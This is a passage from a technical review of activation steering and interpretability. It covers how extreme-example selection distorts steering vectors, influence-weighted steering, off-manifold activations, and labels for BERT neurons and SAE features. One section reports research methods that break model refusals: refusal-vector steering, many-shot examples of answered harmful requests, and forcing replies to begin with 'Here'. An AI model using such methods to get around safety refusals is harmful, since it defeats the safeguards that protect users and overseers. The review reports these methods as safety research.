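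Preacher and colleagues warn mainly that extreme groups inflate standardised effect sizes, such as correlations. A correlation of 0.5 in the full population rises to about 0.62 among the top and bottom quarters, 0.72 among the top and bottom tenths, and 0.84 among the top and bottom 1%. Preacher (2015) notes that the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5, and that the slope of the regression line remains unbiased. The slope is unbiased only if the relationship is linear, which nobody can check after discarding the middle. In steering, selection may therefore leave a vector's direction intact but exaggerate how well the two poles separate along it.

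They also dispute the idea that scores in the middle are the least reliable. In their worked example, a questionnaire with 15 items of moderate difficulty, reliability is 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the outer quarters raises it to 0.88, but only because the combined group contains two widely separated clusters. A classifier may behave differently, since it is usually least certain near its decision boundary. Whether the middle of a ranking is noisier than the ends therefore depends on the score.

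### Directions from the best- and worst-scored examples

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) used extreme groups to edit images, in a method called InterFaceGAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image; this GAN used 512 numbers. The researchers generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scoring network could be wrong about ambiguous ones, such as middle-aged people. They then trained a linear classifier on the 512 numbers to separate the two groups. Moving a face's numbers at right angles to the classifier's boundary changed the attribute, for example by making the person look older.

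The classifiers were 95.6% to 100% accurate on held-out faces from the two extremes, but only 75% to 90% accurate on the other 480,000. For age, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 75.3%. Errors by the scoring network, which also labeled the ambiguous faces, may explain some of this drop. Even so, accuracy on the extremes was a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary faces, but the editing directions were still useful.

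This worked well partly because the pool was unusually convenient. The 512 numbers are independent and have equal variance, so selecting by a linear score cannot change the direction. Some attributes were still linked. Making a face older also tended to make it more male, and the cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49. Selection didn't create this link, because the age and gender scores had a correlation of 0.42 across all 500,000 faces. The researchers trace it to the GAN's training photographs, and they removed it by subtracting from the age direction its component along the gender direction.

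The same correction failed in an intermediate layer of another generator, StyleGAN, where the values follow no fixed distribution. Moving along the age direction there added glasses even though that direction was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was little to subtract. A language model's activations are more like the values in this layer than like independent random numbers.

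A forum post, *Unsupervised activation steering*, describes a way to build a steering vector for the style of a collection of texts without labelled examples of opposing styles. The method cuts each text into three parts. A language model reads the first part and writes many candidates for the second. A candidate scores well if it makes the real third part more likely. The steering vector is the mean activation over the best candidates minus the mean over the worst. The author warned that strong selection could favour candidates that are "out of distribution relative to the dataset". This is the same risk of selection drift, here away from the collection of texts. The author's first attempts did not seem to work, and the post gives no measurements, so we can't tell whether drift was the reason.

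### Scoring examples by their influence

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, keep all the examples but give more weight to those that best express the concept. They argue that a plain average over examples includes unrelated concepts and depends too heavily on a few tokens. Their weights come from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if it trained slightly more on a given example, whether or not that example was in its training data.

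They compute the score in four steps:

1. Write prompts with two possible endings, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. For the concept "giraffe", a sentence about seeing something tall through a window might end with a giraffe or with a cloud. The measure of the concept is how much more likely the model finds the first ending, per token.
2. Find the change in the model's parameters that would raise this measure fastest. This is the gradient of the measure. Scaling the gradients from all the prompts to equal length and averaging them gives one overall direction, q.
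3. For each candidate example x, find the change in the parameters that would make the model predict x better. This is −∇L(x), where L(x) is the model's prediction error on x.
4. Compare the two changes, giving less credit to changes that would disturb the model's other predictions.

The result is

influence of x = qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ (−∇L(x)).

The matrix G describes how sharply the model's predictions on some reference text respond to each change in the parameters, and the small constant λ makes the matrix invertible.

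Suppose the model has only two parameters and q = (1, 1). Training on comment A would change the parameters by (1, 0), and training on comment B would change them by (0, 1). Without the correction, both comments score 1. If G + λI has the value 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the correction lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 1. A's score falls because the first parameter affects many other predictions.

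The true G is far too large to compute, so Dixon and colleagues use a standard approximation that treats each weight matrix separately. The approximation also lets them split the influence by layer and give each example a different weight at each layer. They estimate G from 100 Wikipedia extracts, so the correction protects the model's behaviour on encyclopedia text, which may differ from its behaviour on the data in use.

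Scoring examples by influence differs from scoring them by the projection of their activations on a concept direction. For toxic comments and the model Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

### From scores to weights

At each layer, Dixon and colleagues rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then convert them into weights with a softmax. An example with rescaled score z gets the weight

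w = exp(z/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all examples).

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very high temperature gives every example nearly the same weight, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring example. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans) also uses probability weighting, to find a model's representation of gender without labelled data.

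Survey researchers have a simple measure of how much such weights reduce a sample, Kish's effective sample size. For weights that add up to one, it is

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … ).

Take four examples with rescaled scores of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34:

| Temperature | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.22, 0.19 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 0.61, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 | 2.25 |
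| 0.5 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.00 | 1.40 |

Top-k selection gives k examples a weight of 1/k and the rest zero, so its effective sample size is k. Dixon and colleagues measured the effective sample size of their weights on 1,000 randomly chosen comments and found values between 10 and 100 in the middle layers, which they consider the most important for steering. Their weighting is therefore fairly strong, about as concentrated as keeping only the top 1% to 10% of comments.

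A softmax moves the averages less than a hard cut-off does. If the scores are normally distributed, weights with an effective size of 100 out of 1,000 raise the average score by 1.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.755 for the top 10%. But the influence scores had heavy tails, and in that case a softmax can put most of the weight on an outlier. In a set of 1,000 comments with otherwise roughly normal scores, one comment 8 standard deviations above the mean would get about 65% of the weight at a temperature of 1.

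The effective sample size measures how noisy a weighted average is, and it does not detect bias. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the formula ignores the examples and uses only their weights. One hundred equally weighted copies of one comment would have an effective size of 100, so that figure is no evidence that the weighted comments represent toxic comments in general. The paper also shows that the same weights can be good for estimating one quantity and very bad for another. Its analysis covers weights that correct a mismatch between two distributions, while influence weights create a mismatch on purpose.

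### Gains and costs

Dixon and colleagues tested their weights with two existing steering methods. Both replace each number a in an activation with αa + β, choosing α and β so that activations from one set of examples resemble those from another. If α is 1, this adds the difference between the two sets' means. The closed-form method calculates α and β by pairing the two sets' values in order of size and fitting a straight line. The jointly trained method learns α and β for all layers together, with a penalty on the number and size of the changes.

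In each experiment, they weighted only one pole and gave the examples in the other equal weights. They weighted the sentences about an object to make a model mention it, and the toxic comments to make a model less toxic.

The table gives each result without weighting and then with it. The concept score is the share of outputs that a judge model classified as mentioning the object, averaged over seven objects. A judge model also rated toxicity, where lower is better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25.

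| Task and method | Model | Toxicity or concept score | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, jointly trained | Gemma-2-2B | 0.095 → 0.018 | 32 → 35 | 0.520 → 0.520 |
| Less toxicity, jointly trained | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.101 → 0.052 | 26 → 25 | 0.554 → 0.554 |
| Less toxicity, closed-form | Gemma-2-2B | 0.083 → 0.031 | 32 → 52 | 0.524 → 0.438 |
| Less toxicity, closed-form | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.257 → 0.177 | 26 → 35 | 0.517 → 0.276 |
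| Mention an object, jointly trained | Gemma-2-2B | 0.544 → 0.584 | 55 → 62 | 0.499 → 0.489 |
| Mention an object, jointly trained | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.287 → 0.420 | 45 → 150 | 0.497 → 0.410 |
| Mention an object, closed-form | Gemma-2-2B | 0.708 → 0.721 | 91 → 1,010 | 0.466 → 0.267 |
| Mention an object, closed-form | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.251 → 0.029 | 39 → 185,000 | 0.431 → 0.289 |

The best results are for toxicity with joint training. On Gemma, weighting cut toxicity by about four fifths without lowering the MMLU score, and toxicity also fell sharply when measured with a second classifier. The benefit was much smaller on two other collections of prompts, where toxicity on Gemma fell from 0.041 to 0.034 and from 0.083 to 0.073.

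With the closed-form method, weighting did more harm than good for object concepts. On Gemma, it raised the concept score by only 0.013, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between objects, and left MMLU accuracy close to chance. On Llama, the concept score was slightly below the unsteered model's 0.035, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

Weighting had mixed results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With 1,024 pairs of true and false answers, closed-form weighting on Gemma raised the probability the model gave to true answers from 0.400 to 0.482. The share of questions on which the model ranked a true answer first did not improve (0.256 without weighting and 0.255 with it).

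### What remains unclear about the cause

Dixon and colleagues compared the methods at the same nominal strength and left a comparison at equal capability to future work. Weighting probably strengthens the intervention as well as changing its direction, because the most influential examples tend to lie further from the other pole. Some of the gains and losses in the table may therefore come from this added strength.

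Their additional runs, which left the first and last layers unchanged, allow a rough comparison at similar capability. For toxicity on Gemma with joint training, weighting in these runs cut toxicity from 0.071 to 0.029, while MMLU went from 0.541 to 0.536 and perplexity stayed at about 31. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from a stronger intervention that also reduced capability. For object concepts on Gemma with the closed-form method, the weighted version in these runs scored 0.700, with an MMLU score of 0.364. The unweighted version applied to all layers did better on both measures, scoring 0.708 with an MMLU score of 0.466.

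Selection drift might explain part of the failures, but how a method uses the weighted examples also matters. The closed-form and jointly trained methods used the same influence weights, yet on Gemma's object concepts MMLU was 0.267 with the closed-form method and 0.489 with the jointly trained one. The closed-form method may do worse because it copies the spread of the weighted examples as well as their mean. If all the weight were on a single example, α would be zero, and the method would replace each number in the activation with a constant, whatever the input. Weights spread over 10 to 100 examples are less extreme, but if those examples are alike, the method still removes some of the differences between inputs.

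Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first shuffles the weights among the examples, which keeps the effective sample size the same but breaks the link with influence. The second weights examples by their projection on a concept direction, which takes much less compute than influence. Without these controls, we don't know whether the gains on toxicity depend on influence functions or whether another relevant score would work as well.

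### Conditions for selection to help

Selection should help most when the score is closely tied to the target property and the pole labels are unreliable. The face-editing scores came from a network trained on human labels for each attribute, and the influence scores came from sentences written to express the concept. Membership scores had no such link to refusal, and Bodin and colleagues note that selecting by them is useful only to the extent that the pool contains examples relevant to the model's fine-tuning. But if the score itself defines the poles, a better score leaves fewer mislabeled examples for selection to remove. Splitting the ranking in half puts 14% of examples in the wrong pole when the score's correlation with the target is 0.9, compared with 25% when it is 0.71.

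The score should also behave similarly in both poles, so that unwanted shifts cancel. But the toxicity results show that weighting only one pole can work. This may be because toxic comments vary widely in how toxic they are, while most non-toxic comments are about equally free of toxicity.

Mild selection is safer than strict selection when the poles shift unequally, because the unwanted part of the vector grows as selection gets stricter. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a mild rule, building a toxicity vector from texts above the 60th percentile of a toxicity score and texts below the 40th, paired at random. If the scores were normally distributed, the poles' average scores would be about 1.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 5.3 for the top and bottom 1%.

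Some evidence also suggests that having more examples matters more than having extreme ones. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested vectors for 50 behaviours on a Llama model and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered. Using more examples reduced the separation but improved steering, so they recommend collecting more contrasting examples over searching for the most distinct ones. Braun found that separation did predict reliable steering, but used a measure that divides by the spread within each pole. Bas and Novak did not rank examples by a score, so their result bears only indirectly on top-k selection. Still, it suggests that someone with 10,000 scored requests should hesitate to discard 9,800 of them to get clearer examples.

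## How selection drift differs from drift caused by steering, and how one feeds the other

The phrase "out of distribution" has two meanings in work on steering. It can mean that the inputs used to build a vector don't represent the reference distribution, which is selection drift. It can also mean that adding a vector to a running model produces activations that no ordinary input would produce. These are called off-manifold activations because the activations of ordinary inputs are pictured as lying on or near a curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space of possible activations.

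Selection drift can occur without any steering. Suppose a researcher computes a refusal vector from the 128 most likely refusals and uses it only to flag requests by projecting their activations onto it. The vector may point in the wrong direction, but nobody edits the model's activations, so they all come from real requests.

The reverse, drift from steering without drift from selection, happened in an experiment by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave a small Llama model long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The lists were representative because they were drawn at random, not selected by a score. The researchers averaged the activations for lists with mean 300 and for lists with mean 700, both with standard deviation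 100, and added half the difference between the averages to activations from the mean-300 lists. This moved the centre of the predictions to 500, as intended, but made them far too spread out. The activations for means between 300 and 700 lie on a curve, and steering in a straight line moved activations off it. When the researchers steered along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

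### No prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations almost surely match no prompt's activations. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. At a given layer, these prompts produce finitely many points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one of them is zero.

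The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors with at least two examples per pole. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next. The proof assumes that the model's activation functions are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), that its weights started from random values, and that training took a finite number of steps. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers store them with limited precision.

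The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns only exact matches. It applies to every non-zero dose, including one too small to change a single word of the output, so we can't use it to tell mild steering from destructive steering. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

Their experiments are more informative about distance. They used the SipIt algorithm, which recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that matches. On three small chat models, it recovered prompts from ordinary activations. On activations steered with a refusal vector or an "evil" persona vector, it failed at the first token for every prompt. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead of an exact match, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high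 doses. The steered activations were therefore far from those of every candidate, but the original prompt was usually still the closest.

SipIt considers only prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, a Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

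In another test, the researchers made models begin their replies with the word "Here". This broke the refusals of most models they tried, but it never worked on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to withstand changes to its activations. Steering still broke that version's refusals for 91% of harmful requests. A successful steering vector in a safety test is therefore not evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with text.

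### How validity falls with the dose

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why strong steering makes text incoherent. For each prompt, they took a pair of answers that express opposite sides of a concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and measures how far the model leans towards one side. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives one of the two answers, and measures whether it can still do the task. On two chat models, preference rose roughly linearly at small doses and then levelled off. Utility was highest near a dose of zero and fell in both directions.

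Their explanation assumes that activations normally lie near a manifold and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from there. They call this reliability validity, a number between 0 and 1. For a positive dose α, they model its average as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)²/L)^(−p).

Here α₊ is the dose at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how quickly validity falls on either side of that dose, and p sets the shape of the decline. Negative doses have their own three constants. The two measures are then

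preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

utility = c′·D(α) + b′

where k depends on how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants. The dose raises preference directly through kα, but it affects utility only through the loss of validity.

For example, with the invented values α₊ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, k = 1 and c = b = 0, doses of 1, 2 and 4 give validities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preferences of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the dose from 2 to 4 therefore weakens the intended effect and makes the text worse.

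The formulas fit the measured curves very well. For difference-of-means vectors, they account for 95% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% of the variation in utility. But this is only weak evidence for the explanation, because Xu and colleagues inferred validity from the same curves they were fitting and did not measure the distance to any manifold. Their formula for utility also has eight adjustable constants, enough to fit many hump-shaped curves whatever causes them.

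*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It describes a way to move steered activations back towards the manifold while keeping their meaning. On a Llama model steered with SAE features, this correction improved the trade-off between the strength of the concept and the fluency of the text, which suggests that being off the manifold does harm. The steering vectors in these experiments were very large, and often had to be at least as long as the activation itself. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that past the chosen dose, the benefits of steering level off while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse.

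### Straight and curved paths

Some concepts have a known order, so researchers can trace the manifold and steer along it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged a Llama model's activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a closed loop with the days in order.

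They then moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, in a straight line or along the curve. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day's activation lies. On the curved path, the model's answer shifted smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day.

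To put numbers on this, they fitted a second curve to the model's answers without any intervention, and added up how far the steered answers strayed from it along each path:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Curved paths strayed 2.8 times less on average, though they still strayed a fair amount for letters and ages. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the answers change in the natural way. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. This supports the view that the curve's shape matters for behaviour and isn't just a by-product of how the researchers drew it.

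It's unclear how much of this applies to refusal, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work. Refusal has no obvious sequence of intermediate states to fit a curve through. Steering may also go wrong at a different point. The weekday paths start and end at natural averages and go wrong in between, whereas refusal steering often continues well past the target pole's average. In the refusal study, Bodin and colleagues tried doses of up to about 12 with vectors of length one, while the averages for refused and answered requests on Llama were only 3.6 apart.

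### Distance and damage

One could object that almost any intervention takes activations off the manifold, usually without obvious harm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides good support for the first part. Researchers often copy some entries of one activation into another to see what changes. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that something like this must eventually happen unless the natural region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on real models, including adding a mean difference and rebuilding activations with an SAE. All three produced activations that were distributed differently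 from natural ones, even though such methods often achieve the expected behaviour.

Some of these departures have no effect. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, and any part of the change that the matrix maps to zero disappears. A later layer may also depend only on a value's sign, so changing its size makes no difference.

Other departures change how the model reaches its answer. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if the total output of three hidden units is above zero. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first member of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now classifies this activation as A, as intended, but only because of the third unit, which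 adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is 0.5 here and zero for all four natural activations. The steering vector was computed from every member of both classes, so selection did not contribute to this effect.

Whether this counts as damage depends on the purpose. Someone trying to learn how the network recognises class A would be misled, even though the push succeeds in making the network answer "A". The push can also have delayed side effects. In an extended version of the network, it makes a third class easier to trigger, which nobody would notice without testing the right contexts.

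We therefore need to measure distance and damage separately. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) measured both in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that tends to keep thinking long after it could have answered. Their vector is the mean activation after the model has settled on an answer minus the mean activation before, and adding it makes the model stop sooner. When they applied a push equal to 10% of the average activation length, accuracy on maths problems was 14% at layer 6, 56% at layer 18 and 72% at layer 24, the same as without steering. Some of the loss probably came from stopping before the model had found the answer, but pushes of the same relative size still had very different effects on accuracy.

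They then trained the model to stop early without an added vector by adjusting only the layers up to layer 18. Some variants learned to reproduce the whole steered activation. Others learned only to increase the activation's projection on the halt vector, which left all other directions free to change. To measure the change in those directions, Jayabahu and Adeleke removed each activation's component along the vector and calculated how far the rest had moved from its value in the original model. They call this off-axis drift and express it as a multiple of the original steering push.

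| What the variants learned to match | Off-axis drift | Drift per unit of movement along the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole steered activation (2 variants) | 0.27 to 0.30 | 2.1 to 3.7 |
| Projection only (8 variants) | 0.47 to 1.19 | 5.2 to 6.3 |

Variants with more drift tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The variant with the most drift produced 43% more reasoning instead of less, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 57%.

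However, most variants stayed within the original model's own spread. Jayabahu and Adeleke set a limit that the original model's activations exceed 1% of the time. Nine of the ten variants exceeded it on at most 1.1% of tokens, and the tenth exceeded it on 4.0%. One variant reasoned 38% longer and lost 24 percentage points of accuracy, with only 0.4% of its tokens past the limit. A test that only checked for activations outside the normal range would have missed this failure. An activation can be within that range and still be wrong for its context. For example, replacing the activation for "Tuesday" with the one for "Friday" gives a normal activation and a wrong answer.

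The correlation doesn't establish that drift caused the damage. Jayabahu and Adeleke tried to test this by penalising off-axis drift in a projection-only variant, but the penalty also suppressed almost all movement along the halt vector, so the result was uninformative. They also studied only one model, and the drift came from retraining its weights. Still, the experiment shows why it helps to record drift and damage together. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this for ordinary steering, tracking activation shift and text quality as the dose increases.

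### How selection makes the push larger

Selecting extreme examples can increase steering drift by making the steering vector longer. In the earlier example of circular selection, the refused and answered poles were 3 standard deviations apart, and keeping only the outer 10% of each raised the separation to 6.5 standard deviations.

A dose of 1 with the original vector moves an average answered request to the mean of the refused requests. The same dose with the new vector moves it 2.2 times as far, to 3.5 standard deviations beyond that mean. If the projections are normally distributed, only about one refused request in 4,500 is that extreme. Even if the new vector's direction is exactly right, the larger push is much more likely to take activations off the manifold.

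The vector's extra length may also explain part of the rise in perplexity that Dixon and colleagues saw with influence weighting. Selection can also shorten the vector, as it did for Min-K%++ on Llama.

The second way in which selection adds to steering drift is by turning the vector. If a vector of length one is at an angle θ to the intended direction, a dose α moves the activation by α·cos θ along that direction and by α·sin θ sideways. To move it a distance a along the intended direction, the total push has to be

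a / cos θ.

The Min-K%++ vector on Llama had a cosine of 0.646 with the whole-pool vector. If we take the whole-pool vector as the intended direction, the Min-K%++ vector needs 1/0.646 = 1.55 times the push to move the activation equally far in that direction. That larger push also moves the activation sideways by 1.18 times the intended distance. A dose of 12 would move the activation only 7.8 units in the intended direction. This fits with how often the text degenerated before the response flipped, although the harm from a sideways push also depends on how the later layers respond to it.

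Scaling every vector to length one solves the first problem, since equal doses then move activations by equal distances. It leaves the angle unchanged, because it multiplies every entry in a vector by the same number. Jayabahu and Adeleke set the dose as a fraction of the average activation length, which makes doses easier to compare between layers but also leaves the angle unchanged.

Increasing the steering strength for each vector until the desired behaviour appears also compensates for differences in vector length. But this can make errors in direction harder to notice, because a vector with the wrong direction may produce as many refusals as an accurate one, though with stronger steering and more side effects.

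## Top-activating examples and the labels given to neurons and features

Researchers also rank inputs by a score to describe what a neuron or SAE feature responds to. They run a large corpus through the model, record the unit's activation at every token, and keep the passages where it was strongest. These top-activating examples are passages from the corpus, not inputs optimised to maximise the activation. A person or a language model then reads them and writes a label describing what they have in common, such as "requests for help with a crime". Unrepresentative examples can make the label wrong, just as they can make a steering vector point in the wrong direction.

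In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) automated this work for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and had it write a label. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

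Top-activating examples are extreme even among the inputs that activate a feature, just as a model's most likely text is not typical of what it generates. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, or about 1,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million. Its top 20 examples are only 2% of those active tokens and one token in 500,000 of the whole corpus. If q is the fraction of the corpus selected, the formula log(1/q) puts these examples 13 nats from the corpus, compared with 4.6 nats for a top 1%.

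A label written from top-activating examples may fit the strongest activations but not the moderate ones. It may change when the researcher uses a different corpus. It may also describe a pattern that often appears in text without activating the neuron or feature.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

In the best-known demonstration of the corpus problem, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. This layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran the unmodified model on several corpora and read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221.

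| Corpus | Number of sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They describe historical events and open with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Each corpus suggests a convincing label, and the three labels have nothing to do with each other.

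To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, and asked annotators to note any pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and some were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, 82% of the random directions' sets and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four corpora, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns.

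Perhaps the most worrying result is that the top sentences for random directions looked as coherent as those for a neuron, even though there is no particular reason for BERT to represent a concept along a random direction. A clear pattern among the top-ranked examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each corpus. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten along almost any direction will include some that resemble each other. The third is that the annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns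 per direction and another reported 1.6.

Unusual sentences also appeared often among the top-activating examples. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others made up 48% of all top-ten places. A single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But these outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

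They also distinguish between global and dataset-level directions. A concept becomes more common along a global direction from any starting point. Along a dataset-level direction, this happens only within the region that one corpus occupies, so a label based on that direction may be correct for that corpus and wrong elsewhere. Some concepts may have no direction and exist only as clusters of similar sentences.

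Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global directions by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In any one corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. The frequency rose in all four corpora, or fell in all four, for only about 1.6% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT seems to have some global directions, but most associations found in one corpus did not hold in all the others.

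Later work suggests that the corpus still matters for SAE features, though perhaps less. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored features on the Pile and C4, two large general text collections. The ten best-scoring features on one collection overlapped with the ten best on the other only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. By automatic measures, though, the labels remained similar when the corpus changed, unlike the labels for neuron 221.

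The corpus also determines which features can get a label. In one large SAE, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated on the 10 million tokens they used. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

### Patterns below the top of the range

In BERT, the ten sentences that most activated a neuron often differed between two corpora in how strongly they activated it, as well as in subject. In 62% of comparisons, the two ranges of activation did not overlap, so the strongest activations in one corpus were only moderate compared with the other's. Some of the disagreement between corpora may therefore come from comparing strong activations with moderate ones.

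The top examples can also hide a pattern within a single dataset. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) showed this in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, using a small image classifier they had deliberately biased. The network learned to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position was a useful but unreliable clue.

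The researchers ranked images by the network's output for "square". The top six were all large squares of similar size, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then randomly sampled six images near the point where the output changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere.

The bias may have been visible there because a heart with an output near zero, instead of a strongly negative one, must have had something that counted in favour of "square". Being on the left would do that. Similarly, something must have counted against a square with an output near zero. At the top of the ranking, size seems to have mattered more than position, and six images are too few to reveal a slight preference for the left.

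We can't judge how common the problem is from two sets of six images, but Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 SAE features. They wrote labels from three kinds of sample: top examples only, random activating examples, and examples from each tenth (decile) of the activation range. A second language model then used each label to judge which of 200 texts would activate the feature. Of these texts, 100 activated it, ten from each decile, and 100 did not.

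Labels from top examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature. But they missed more of the texts that did, especially those that activated it weakly, and were less accurate overall than labels from either of the broader samples. They tended to be concise and specific, and they described the top examples well but the rest of the feature's range badly.

### Matching text that leaves the feature inactive

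A label can fit every activating example and still describe text that often fails to activate the feature. Reading activating examples cannot reveal this, because the failures are not among them. To measure how often a feature fails in this way, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature, including the top 10, and had it write 10 similar passages. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it. The method uses no label, so a badly worded label cannot cause a low score.

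They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They excluded features that activated too rarely or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity, meaning that they activated on most passages resembling their own examples. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) failed on at least half of such passages, and 23 of those failed on at least 80%.

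With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 features may be there by chance. A feature that activates on 70% of similar text has a 15% chance of activating on five or fewer of ten such passages. Its chance of activating on two or fewer is 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

The generated passages may also have failed to activate their feature because they imitated its activating examples poorly. In a test of this explanation, people rated 62 failed passages mixed with real activating examples and unrelated text. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

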